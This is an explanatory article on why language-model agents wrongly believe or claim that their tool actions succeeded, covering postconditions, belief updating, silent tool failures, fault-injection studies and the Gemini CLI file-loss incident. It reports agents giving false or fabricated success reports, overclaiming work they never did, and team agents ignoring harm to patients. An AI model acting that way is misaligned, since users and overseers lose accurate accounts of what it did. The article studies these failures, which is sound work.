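# When an AI agent should distrust its own belief that an action succeeded

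## Background: actions, tool responses and claims of success

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, finds the tool requests in that text, runs the tools, and adds the results to the model's next input. A tool can be anything a program can call, such as a search of a flight database, a command that writes a file, or a function that refunds a card payment.

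The agent works in a loop. It reads the task and the record of everything so far, reasons in text about the next step, calls a tool, reads the response, and starts again. When it judges the task finished, it stops calling tools and writes a closing message. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) traces this pattern to ReAct, an early scheme in which the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The paper also notes that the pattern came with an assumption that the response to a tool call faithfully reflects what the call did. That is often true, and the agent often has no other evidence of what happened.

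### World state, tool response, belief and report

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that tells a customer it has updated the reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The airline's database contains no record of this.

It helps to distinguish four things. The world state is what is actually the case, here the contents of the database. The tool response is the message that the refund tool returned, if the agent called it. The agent's belief is what it takes to have happened, and its report is what it tells the customer. In Advani's example the report doesn't match the world state, but that mismatch alone doesn't show where the error occurred. The refund tool may have returned a success message for a refund that never happened, or it may have returned an error that the agent ignored. The agent may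 also never have called the tool. Banerjee describes this last case in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, on Salesforce's engineering blog, where the agent tells the customer that it has processed the refund but the invoice is still open.

The customer gets the same message in each case. Checking the database would reveal the problem in every case, but the agent only needs to do so if the tool falsely reported success. If the tool returned an error or the agent never called it, the agent's own record already contains the evidence.

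### Tool calls and postconditions

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues write a tool call as (a, r, S, S′), where a is the action the agent sends, r is the response it gets back, and S and S′ are the world states before and after the call. In the airline example, a is the request to refund $686, r is whatever the refund tool returned, and S and S′ are the contents of the database before and after. The agent sees a and r but never sees S′ directly, so it can only make another call and read another response. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents under a similar setup. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the database, and each tool call turns a state and an action into a new state and an observation, which corresponds to r.

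Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call a tool atomic if r always matches the change from S to S′. Real tools can wrongly report either failure or success. A refund request can go through while the reply gets lost, so that r is a timeout error but S′ contains the refund. An operation with several parts can also complete only some of them and still return a web service's success code.

Success therefore needs a definition that leaves r out. A postcondition is a yes-or-no test on the world state after the action, written C(S′), which equals 1 if the intended effects are all there and 0 otherwise. For an agent that records an invoice, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give roughly this:

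C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number matches the one in a] ∧ [its amount matches the one in a]

The sign ∧ means "and". Since r does not appear in the formula, a misleading response cannot make the test true. All three parts matter, because a test for the row alone would pass a row with the wrong amount.

Somebody has to write C, since, as the same authors point out, no system can infer it from the call alone. It is easy to leave something out. In another of their tasks, the agent must create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. The postcondition they print covers the customer's status and activation time, so it would still hold if the customer had received the message twice. Side effects on other records are a further difficulty. Banerjee considers an agent that refunds the right invoice but also alters another customer's record. To catch that, the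 test has to compare S′ with S, because S′ alone does not show which entries are new.

A task can also fail even when the actions in it succeed. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did. The edit satisfied its own postcondition ("the file contains the new lines") but not the task's ("the tables exist").

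### Outcome against claim

Setting the postcondition against the agent's claim gives four cases.

| | The agent claims success | The agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The postcondition holds** | True success | Success reported as failure |
| **The postcondition does not hold** | False success | Honest failure |

The airline agent's claim that it had issued a refund, when it had not, is a false success. If the agent had told the customer that it could not issue the refund, the database would look the same, but the case would be an honest failure and the customer could try something else. The reverse error, reporting a success as a failure, gets less attention, but a lost reply can easily cause it. The refund goes through, but the agent sees a timeout and tells the customer that it failed. Somebody may then try again, and the airline would pay twice.

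Some runs don't fit the table. Advani sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by the wording of the closing message and set 361 aside as ambiguous because they matched the patterns for both claims or for neither. An agent may also end a run without making a claim. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, tested models that control a simulated household robot, see only through its camera, and get no signal that an action has worked. The models were supposed to end each episode with a report, which the researchers scored separately from the state of the house. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B brought about the required state in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes, but they did so and also reported correctly in 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B thus failed to report correctly on more than half of the goals it had reached, and it often ran out of steps without reporting.

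The right-hand column of the table can also be empty. Some agents never declare failure, so their claims of success don't show whether a particular task succeeded. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents that operate a computer through its screen. The stronger one never declared failure, though it did not complete every task. Advani found that two agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, and left them out of the analysis.

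### How a false report comes about

Researchers still dispute whether a language model believes anything in the human sense. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) avoid this dispute by defining a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. They then distinguish accuracy, which is whether the belief is true, from honesty, which is whether the model's statement matches its belief. People often confuse the two. An agent can therefore make a false report because its belief is false or because it misreports a true belief.

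*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses football to show how an honest claim can be false. A linesman wrongly signals offside, and the referee trusts the signal and gives offside. An agent that trusts a false tool response is in much the same position. In one run from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a success code that the experimenters had forged, and declared the job finished without checking the order. In the football example, another referee makes an honest but false call because he wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken a bribe and disregards their signals, which are in fact always correct. An agent that distrusted all tool responses would be in a similar position to this second referee.

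It is harder to establish that an agent correctly believed its action had failed but reported success anyway. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which the same Gemini model, asked to clean up a mailbox, used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found false claims of success in 22.8% of responses even when the tool's failure was plainly visible. These cases don't prove that the agent lied, because it may have had evidence of the failure without believing that the action had failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) argues that an agent often treats an error as a minor glitch and continues as if the tool had worked, without any aim to deceive. On that reading, the mailbox report is closer to an honest mistake than to a lie.

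Examining a model's internal activity gives only limited evidence of what it believes. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Laundering*, studied small models that decide whether an agent should stop or carry on. In one case, the task was to turn on Wi-Fi. The agent's notes recorded success, but the current screen showed the switch still off. The model assigned a probability of 0.65 to stopping. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, estimated the probability that the step had worked at 0.00. It is not obvious which number is the model's belief. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, report a related mismatch in a maze-like game. When asked separately, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way, but it still chose that direction. They also warn that a successful probe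 shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Many studies of models' beliefs actually measure their reports. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) compares the "believed" success of robot-controlling models with their actual success, but "believed" success is the status that the model enters when it ends the task. The data therefore can't distinguish a model that wrongly believes it succeeded from one that reports success while believing it failed.

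Overclaiming is a useful concept partly because it avoids the problem. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) defines it as a final response that reports work the agent's own transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. The test requires no guess about intent and does not depend on the quality of the delivered work. Overclaiming overlaps with false success, but either can occur without the other. The agent that trusted the forged success code reported a false success but did not overclaim, because its transcript contained that code and nothing to contradict it. An agent that finds every defect in a program after opening half the files, then claims to have read every file, has overclaimed even though its work may be sound.

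### Why benchmarks score the final state

If the closing message can be false, it is a poor basis for grading. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which may end with "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues had already built τ-bench around this distinction. They wrote each task so that the airline's or shop's rules allow only one correct final database. The conversation can vary, and at the end a program compares the database with the correct one. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever saves more money. The agent passes only if the sole change to the database is the return of that bottle, refunded to the right card, and its messages include two sums the customer wanted to know.

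The alternative is to have a person or another language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent succeeded. People are slow and disagree with each other. Language models do badly too. Advani asked five of them to tell false successes from true ones, and no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. The models did badly because confident closing language made them more likely to answer "completed", whether or not the agent had done the work.

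State-based scoring also has gaps. Yao and colleagues concede that a correct final database may not be enough, since an agent could have issued the return without asking the customer to confirm it. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that checking only the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. A more serious gap for trust is that an agent that falsely claims success and one that honestly reports failure both leave the database wrong, so both score zero. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent completes its tasks, but hardly any evidence that it will admit when it has failed.

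### Loud failures, silent failures and fault injection

A failure is loud if the tool response contains an explicit error, and silent if the action went wrong but the response shows no error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested agents on both kinds. The loud failures were a timeout, a tool that had disappeared and a renamed parameter. In the silent failure, the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

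In the notation above, loudness depends on r and failure depends on S′, so either can occur without the other. The refund that goes through before a timeout has an error in r but nothing wrong in S′. Kraishan's quiet fault is a special case because it corrupts only the returned value and leaves the state as a successful call would have. If the tool returned a success message for the phantom refund, r shows no error but S′ is wrong. An agent that looks only for error messages will miss both the quiet fault and such a phantom refund.

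Kraishan produced these faults on purpose, using a method called fault injection that engineers applied to ordinary computer systems long before there were agents. A layer of software between the agent and its tools makes one chosen call fail in a known way. Later calls work normally, so the agent always has a chance to recover. The experimenter knows what really happened and can compare the agent's reaction with it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also fixed the random seed, so that every method they compared faced the same sequence of faults. Fault-free runs are still needed as a baseline because an agent's results vary from run to run. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The experimenter also chooses how often faults occur, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues caution that their constructed failures are not an estimate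 of how often silent failures happen in ordinary use.

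## How an agent comes to believe that an action worked

Suppose a coding agent decides to make a new folder for some files it has to tidy. It first writes something like "I'll create the folder, then move the files into it", so it is already assuming that the folder will be there. The tool returns a short response, or an empty one, because many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed. The agent then writes "The folder now exists" and goes on to the next step.

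From then on, the sentence is part of the record that the model reads at every step. When the agent plans the move command, it reads that the folder exists. The tool's response is also in the record, at least for a while, but the agent has little reason to go back to it. The sentence doesn't show whether it was based on a detailed confirmation or an empty line.

### What the agent should believe

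There is a standard rule for updating a belief about a world that one can't see directly. It comes from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes, a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the agent's probability that the world is in state s before it takes action a. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action turns state s into state s′. Adding up T(s′ | s, a) b(s) over all states s gives the agent's prediction, the probability of s′ before it reads any response. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of getting response o if the world is now in s′. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

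Suppose the command to create the folder works 90% of the time, never returns an error when it works, and returns an error only half the time when it fails. If the agent sees no error, the folder's existence gets a weight of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its absence gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The agent should then be about 94.7% sure that the folder exists, which is 0.9 divided by the total weight of 0.95.

An agent that treats tool responses as faithful uses the same formula with a mistaken O. It assumes that a failed command always returns an error, so it sets O(no error | folder missing) to 0 instead of 0.5. The weight for a missing folder becomes 0.1 × 0 = 0, so the agent is certain that the folder exists.

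That zero also makes the mistake hard to correct. Suppose both agents now list the directory and don't see the new folder, and that a listing omits an existing folder 1% of the time but never shows one that doesn't exist. The careful agent compares 0.05 × 1 with 0.9 × 0.01 and concludes that the folder is 84.7% likely to be missing. The trusting agent multiplies the new evidence by zero, so it stays certain that the folder exists and has to explain the listing some other way, such as by assuming it looked in the wrong place.

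T can be wrong as well. An agent that assumes its commands always work will believe an action succeeded whatever the response is. And an agent that records a 94.7% belief without its uncertainty treats it as 100%. If it records ten such beliefs and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only 58%.

Language models don't carry out this calculation, so the formula is a standard to compare them with and not a description of what they do. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, ran an experiment that comes close to measuring how far agents trust a response. They used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps on top of a database. They stopped an agent just after it had written to the database, then either kept the write or undid it. Separately, they either kept the tool's success message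 or replaced it with an error stating that no data had changed. Two models, gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5, then took over from there. They completed these shares of the tasks:

| | Response reports success | Response reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The write is in the database** | 48.85% | 38.46% |
| **The write is not in the database** | 28.46% | 45.38% |

An agent that always checked the database itself would do about equally well in both columns. These agents did worse whenever the response was false, by about 17 points when it was a false success message. Six other models then continued from the same stopping points. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models, weaker in gpt-5, and not measurable in gpt-4o-mini.

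The models did not always trust the messages, though. After a false success message, the two main models sent the request again in 52.69% of runs, against 10.38% when the write was there, which suggests that they often discovered the gap. False error messages led to duplicate writes, like the double refund in the earlier airline example. In tasks where the write added a row to the database, claude-sonnet-5 added the row a second time in 51.25% of runs after a false error message, against 3.75% after a true success message. Part of the difference may come from wording, since the error message stated that nothing had changed and the success messages were often less explicit.

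### The Gemini CLI incident

A widely reported case, which the AI Incident Database dates to 21 July 2025, seems to follow the same path, although people still dispute parts of it. Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes him as a product lead at a cybersecurity firm, not a developer.

Gupta published his own account a few days later, and WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) retells it. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new one. The agent correctly replied that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, and proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a folder, then move commands. Gupta couldn't find the new folder and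 asked the agent to undo its work, but the agent couldn't find the files.

Gupta could observe the commands, the agent's messages and the absence of the folder. The claim that mkdir had failed is an inference that came partly from the agent. A Hacker News user, in a thread on the case that appears on frontpage, quoted the agent's message that mkdir had "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location". The agent wrote this explanation afterwards, and its use of "likely" suggests that it had limited evidence.

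Gupta also says the files disappeared because Windows renames a file when a user moves it to a folder that doesn't exist. By his account, each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left. WinBuzzer repeats this as fact. But Gupta had added a disclaimer, which another commenter quoted, that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool works and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

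The overwriting explanation is a doubtful guess. Several commenters on frontpage rejected it, though they also disagreed with each other. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files to a single name and stops with an error. Another wrote that the move command creates the missing folder automatically. A third pointed out that overwriting would have left one file with the folder's name, and no such file appears in the output. Others wondered whether the agent's sandbox, which restricts it to its project folder, had interfered with the commands.

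According to WinBuzzer, Gupta's analysis found that the agent never checked whether mkdir had worked before it started moving files. It may not have been able to. In the message quoted in the thread, the agent wrote that its security settings kept it from searching outside the project folder, and the destination in its move command was outside that folder. If that is right, the agent was sending a user's files to a place it couldn't see. Apart from the response to mkdir, it had no new evidence that the destination folder existed, so its confidence should have stayed close to its prediction, however the files vanished.

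### How the belief outlives its evidence

When the record grows too long for the model's input, the software around the agent often replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. The summary may keep "created the folder" but drop the response it was based on, so the agent can't reread that response at a later step. The same can happen when one agent hands a half-finished task to another.

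Some records already contain errors that look settled. Pakhomov and colleagues also worked with AgentCE-Bench, where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up values and committing them one at a time. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those 1,074 runs, the grid held a wrong value that a tool response had confirmed as set. The response was accurate, but it confirmed only that the tool had set the value.

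They then tested what happens when such an error is missing from the agent's history but remains in the grid. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had committed a wrong value, left the grid as it was, and gave gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 different versions of the history to continue from. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries (usually three) that were correct at the end.

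The models got 50.13% of these entries right with the original history. Their score fell to 43.70% with the cleaned version, in which the record showed the agent setting the correct value although the grid still held the wrong one. When the researchers instead left the error visible and added a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value, the score rose to 65.78%. With a note of the same length that contained no information, it was 50.57%.

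The drop seems odd because the cleaned history contained the right answer and the original did not. One explanation is that an agent uses its history to see what work remains, and doesn't go back to an entry marked as done. That explains at most part of the drop, because 4.13 of the 6.43 points lost came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues offer no mechanism for those. The gain from the note is easier to understand, since most of it came from the entry that the note corrected. But writing such a note requires the correct value, which a program that summarises histories usually won't have. For summaries, the relevant comparison is therefore between the original and the cleaned history, and the agent did better with the original. The researchers edited single entries by hand and did not test an actual summariser, so how often real summaries do this kind of damage is still unknown.

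An agent can also carry a belief over from one task to the next. In the robot study by Shaji and colleagues, the model labels each task as a success or failure in a memory that it can search later. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every run but swapped the two objects in only 75.5% of 306 attempts, so about 75 failures entered its memory as successes. GPT-4.1 also overestimated its success, completing the swap in 44.4% of 81 attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed, but it had only 16 attempts.

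It is less clear whether these false memories did harm. As memories accumulated, Qwen3 Coder got slightly worse at the swap, and the researchers suspect the wrong labels. But GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek got slightly better, and the overall result was inconclusive. The effect was more direct in some tasks, where a model refused to begin because it believed it had already finished. The researchers counted a run as failed after ten such refusals.

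### Reports from other agents

If one agent tells another that it has created the folder, the value of its report depends on what it checked. If it only passed on the absence of an error, its report adds nothing to the original response, and the probability that the folder is missing stays at 5.3% in the example above. An agent that counted the response and the report as separate evidence would apply the factor of 0.5 twice and arrive at 2.7%. If more agents repeated the same message, the probability it calculated would keep falling even though none of them had checked the disk.

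A team has more members who could look, so in principle it could make up for this, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found the opposite for checks of a whole system. The researchers asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager gave each of eight coders one part of the work. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low. The data made it impossible to do both, so every solution had to favour one goal.

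With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, and small for two weaker models. Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. For Mythos Preview, all three were less common in teams, although a team had nine agents that could have run the program on real data.

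The researchers then estimated how much of the gap these behaviours explain. Across all models, the single agent scored 0.241 higher, on a scale where 1 means that the program caught every case. Controlling for whether anyone had tested the program reduced the estimated gap to 0.184. Adding whether anyone had noticed harm reduced the gap to 0.168, and adding whether anyone had tried to fix it reduced the gap to 0.039. Testing accounts for about a quarter of the original gap and acting on a problem for more than half, although the split depends partly on the order in which the researchers added the factors.

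So the teams had trouble partly because nobody looked, and partly because agents saw harm but left it alone when it lay outside their own part of the work. The evidence is weaker on a second task, a news recommender, where the same behaviours explained part of the gap consistently for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues used only Claude models, and they measured tests of a complete program rather than checks on whether one command worked. A coder who relies on a colleague's finished module is in a similar position to an agent that relies on a tool response, but the 59 points don't measure how often teams skip small checks.

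### When "done" comes apart from the world

Misplaced trust in a response can't explain every false belief about success. The tools in the robot study reported failed grasps and placements, and DeepSeek still claimed success in all of its failed runs. Chen and colleagues gave their household robots no success messages at all, so the models had no confirmation to trust too much.

Progress at the time of each false report of success was recorded for ten of the models. Depending on the model, 65 to 88% of these reports came at exactly zero progress, meaning the agent had moved no closer to its target and had changed nothing that mattered for the task. False reports close to the goal were rare or absent, so agents were seldom mistaking a nearly finished task for a finished one. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, compared with 54.0% for GPT-5.4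 and 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The opposite error was just as marked in other models. InternVL3.5-38B ran out of steps without reporting in 201 of the 399 episodes in which it reached the goal. Mostly it kept walking around. The timing of correct reports doesn't suggest that such models are just slow to notice that they have finished. When the ten models did report correctly, each took an average of between 0.9 and 1.9 steps to do so after reaching the goal.

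Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the reports at zero progress, but can't distinguish between them using behaviour alone. The model may misjudge the state of the world, in which case the belief b in the formula is wrong. Or it may use the report as a default way to end the episode, whatever it has seen, in which case the report doesn't depend on b.

In one of their experiments, they added two signals after each action, which showed whether an object was out of reach and whether something blocked the path. Better observations should help a model whose reports follow its beliefs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate, which counts tasks both completed and correctly reported, rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23.0 points, but it replaced few of them with correct ones, and its success rate rose by only 0.9 points. GPT-5.4 still made false reports in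 more than half of its episodes, which fits the default-exit explanation somewhat better, though the new signals didn't show whether the goal had been reached.

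## Failures that return no error, and how often agents notice them

Most software agents get more feedback than those household robots, because every tool call returns something. But a normal-looking response can hide a failure, and some errors don't make clear what happened. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues trace four kinds of problems to the way ordinary networks and databases work, and studies of wrong values add a fifth.

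### What can go wrong behind a response

A request can time out after it has taken effect. The agent sees an error, but the error means only that no reply came in time. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in a sandbox of simulated services where timeouts can happen in several ways. If a request to post an announcement times out, the post may never have gone up, or it may already be online and only the reply was lost. The request may also still be on its way, so that the post appears 90 seconds later. The error message is identical in all three cases. The sandbox also includes a fault that returns no error, in which the network delivers one request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success message, but there are now two posts.

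With delayed visibility, the action has worked but the agent can't see the result yet. Many large services keep several copies of their data, so a read may go to a copy that hasn't received the change. In Li's sandbox, an email takes 120 seconds to appear in a search of the Sent folder. An agent that searches after ten seconds finds nothing and may send the email again.

Partial success means that only some of the requested work happened. An agent may ask a database to insert a batch of rows, and the database may insert only the first half, sometimes returning a success code. Reads can also be partial. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because the tool had returned only half of the rows.

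An agent's write can also conflict with another write to the same data. Unless the service detects the conflict and rejects one of them, both can succeed and still leave the wrong result. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) reproduces this with a file tool that empties an existing file and then fills it with the new text. The experimenters paused a write of "AO" just after it had emptied the file. They let a retry of that write finish, then let a newer write replace the text with "B-EXPANDED", which the tool confirmed. When the paused write resumed, it replaced the first two characters, leaving "AOEXPANDED", which nobody had asked for. A check right after the newer write would have passed, because the damage came later.

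Finally, a tool can return a well-formed but wrong value. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopping platform with a tool that labels users by interest. One user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain tokens for fans. The tool used to label this user "local sports". After an update gives too much weight to the word "blockchain", the tool returns "blockchain" instead. This is a valid label, so nothing about its format suggests a mistake.

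These failures can stay hidden for many steps. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes a coding agent whose command to enter a project folder failed without any output. At step 2, the agent took the empty response as success and started building a website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when another program reported that the folder wasn't a code repository.

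### Why reasoning alone can't settle some responses

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, sets out a general argument about responses that leave the outcome open. Suppose an agent charges a customer's card and gets a timeout. If the charge went through, sending it again will charge the customer twice. If it didn't, not sending it again leaves the bill unpaid. The agent needs to do different things in the two cases, but it has the same observation in both:

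O(committed) = O(not committed)

The agent sees the same observation whether the first charge committed (took effect) or failed, so its method for choosing the next step works the same way in both cases. If it sends the charge again with probability p, it is right with probability p when the first charge failed and 1 − p when it committed. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one case the agent is right no more than half the time. A better model might choose a better p, but it can't make both probabilities high.

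The updating formula from the previous section gives the same result. If a timeout is equally likely whether or not the charge went through, O has the same value in both states and cancels out, so the timeout doesn't change the agent's odds that the charge succeeded.

Those earlier odds can still be useful, because if most timeouts on a service mean that nothing happened, sending the request again will usually be right. Wang accepts that a stronger model may guess well, and claims only that it can't guarantee the correct step. *RetryBench* (2026) penalises a retry that the agent had no good reason to make, even if it caused no duplicate.

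The argument holds only if no single next step is safe in both cases and the agent cannot get more evidence. The first condition fails if the service ignores duplicate requests, because the agent can then safely send the charge again. Whether duplicates are ignored depends on the tool, not the model, which is why Wang's experiment varies the tools and keeps the models fixed.

An agent can often find out whether a request took effect by checking the customer's account, but Li proves that checking isn't always enough. The proof uses two worlds in which a request times out. In world A the request never takes effect, and in world B it takes effect after a long delay. An agent that reliably completes its task in world A must eventually resend the request, because nothing else will complete the task. If the delay in world B is longer than the time the agent takes to resend, plus any lag before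 changes become visible, every read before the resend returns the same result in both worlds. The agent therefore resends the request in world B too, the original request takes effect later, and the action happens twice.

The proof assumes that the agent has no upper limit on the delay and that the service can't recognise repeats. It also applies only to agents that insist on finishing the task themselves. An agent that stops and asks a person can avoid the duplicate.

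Li's experiments with nine recent models fit the argument. When the request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models looked first, found the result, and produced a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same models produced duplicates in 56% of runs, with rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

Waiting before checking didn't help the agents that tried it. In 123 runs with a delayed request, an agent waited at least a minute before sending it again, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these agents were using services where changes take time to appear. They waited for the documented lag, but counted it from the error instead of from when the request took effect. If a request takes effect after 90 seconds and the lag is 120 seconds, the result appears only after 210 seconds, so an agent that counts 120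 seconds from an early timeout will check too soon.

Li also compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether the request had taken effect before the timeout. The agent's first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for pairs of runs of the same situation, so the agents showed no sign of being able to tell the two cases apart. They also rarely reported the uncertainty. In 90% of the 1,279 runs in Li's main experiment that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

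These are simulated services, but payments raise a similar problem. *FinalityBench* (2026) contains 45 pairs of payment cases. In each pair, one payment will go through and the other will fail, but all four system records look the same for both at the moment of decision, and even the authoritative sources return "unknown". The records match only at that moment, so an agent that waited or checked them in a different order might find a difference before the payment settles.

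### How often agents notice

Unlike an ambiguous timeout, a wrong value may contain a clue that something failed, such as a negative price or an impossible date. The first studies of whether language models notice such clues used much simpler settings than those today's agents work in.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on simple arithmetic problems, giving them the output of a broken calculator that might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models tended to copy the wrong result, often with an invented justification. Some scored up to 47 points lower with the broken calculator than with none. Yet the models could often recognise a bad result when asked only whether to accept or reject the output. GPT-4 judged 92% of cases correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79%.

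The models rejected wrong answers more often when more of the digits or symbols had changed. The numerical size of the error mattered much less. Their rejection rate dropped sharply for answers above a million. This suggests that the models were partly reacting to how a number looked and not always checking the sum.

In that experiment, the model only had to judge one output. Kraishan studied the same question in agents partway through longer tasks, using the loud and silent faults described in the first section. Six models worked through 24 tasks involving things like files, share trading and travel bookings. Three were reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer, and three were ordinary versions from the same families.

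To measure how often agents noticed faults, Kraishan had another language model read the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and label whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge wasn't told whether there had been a fault. Its labels matched Kraishan's own in 85.9% of 92 cases.

Across 1,920 trials, the agents noticed a problem in 91.3% of loud failures and 58.8% of silent ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of successful calls. The rates for the three loud faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) were nearly identical, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although these faults require quite different responses. That fits Kraishan's interpretation that the agents react to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result.

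Agents probably complained about some of the 58.8% by coincidence, without noticing the failure. If they complain about 26.8% of results regardless of their content, they notice only about 44% of silent failures, which is (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8). The same correction gives about 88% for loud failures. The assumption is crude, since agents may complain for different reasons in different situations, but the uncorrected 58.8% is likely too high. It is also imprecise because there were only 24 tasks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

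Kraishan's silent fault didn't change the environment, so runs with the fault matched the end state of a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, nearly as often as two fault-free runs matched each other. The harm was more likely to be in what the agent told the user. The 58.8% figure doesn't measure how often an agent would realise that its refund never reached the database. In that case the success message may contain no clue, and the agent could find out only by checking somewhere else.

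Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on ten recent models. They gave every model the same recorded history, taken from real e-commerce workflows, up to one of 167 decision points, whereas each model in Kraishan's study reached the fault by its own route. At the decision point, the history contained the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure. The agent then continued freely.

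The wrong values roughly halved task success compared with correct ones, and models consistently did worse with them than with explicit failures. Agents often failed to suspect a wrong value. When they did suspect it, they didn't always fetch it again, and when they fetched it again, they didn't always use the corrected value in the final answer. Zhang and colleagues added a simple checker that made agents notice and refetch wrong values more often, but final success improved only a little.

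The benchmark leaves out wrong values that used to be correct but are now out of date. To recognise one, an agent would need an earlier value or a date to compare it with, and these tasks provided neither.

### What agents do with incomplete data

Kaynar and colleagues studied agents' final answers rather than whether the agents noticed failures. The agents worked with real files, databases and permissions, and a local web server, on 30 tasks that each had a known correct answer and more than one way to reach it. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault, including denied access, a locked database and truncated data, and sorted the outcomes of 2,100 runs with faults into three groups.

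| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Between 5.5% and 25.9% of runs, depending on the model, ended with a confident false answer. A model that is good at the task may still fabricate an answer when it fails. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated answers more than three times as often.

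"Fabricated" covers any wrong or unsupported value that the agent states as fact, so it is a strong word for some of these answers. The agent that added up half of the revenue table got the right sum for the rows it had, but it wrongly said that the total covered all rows.

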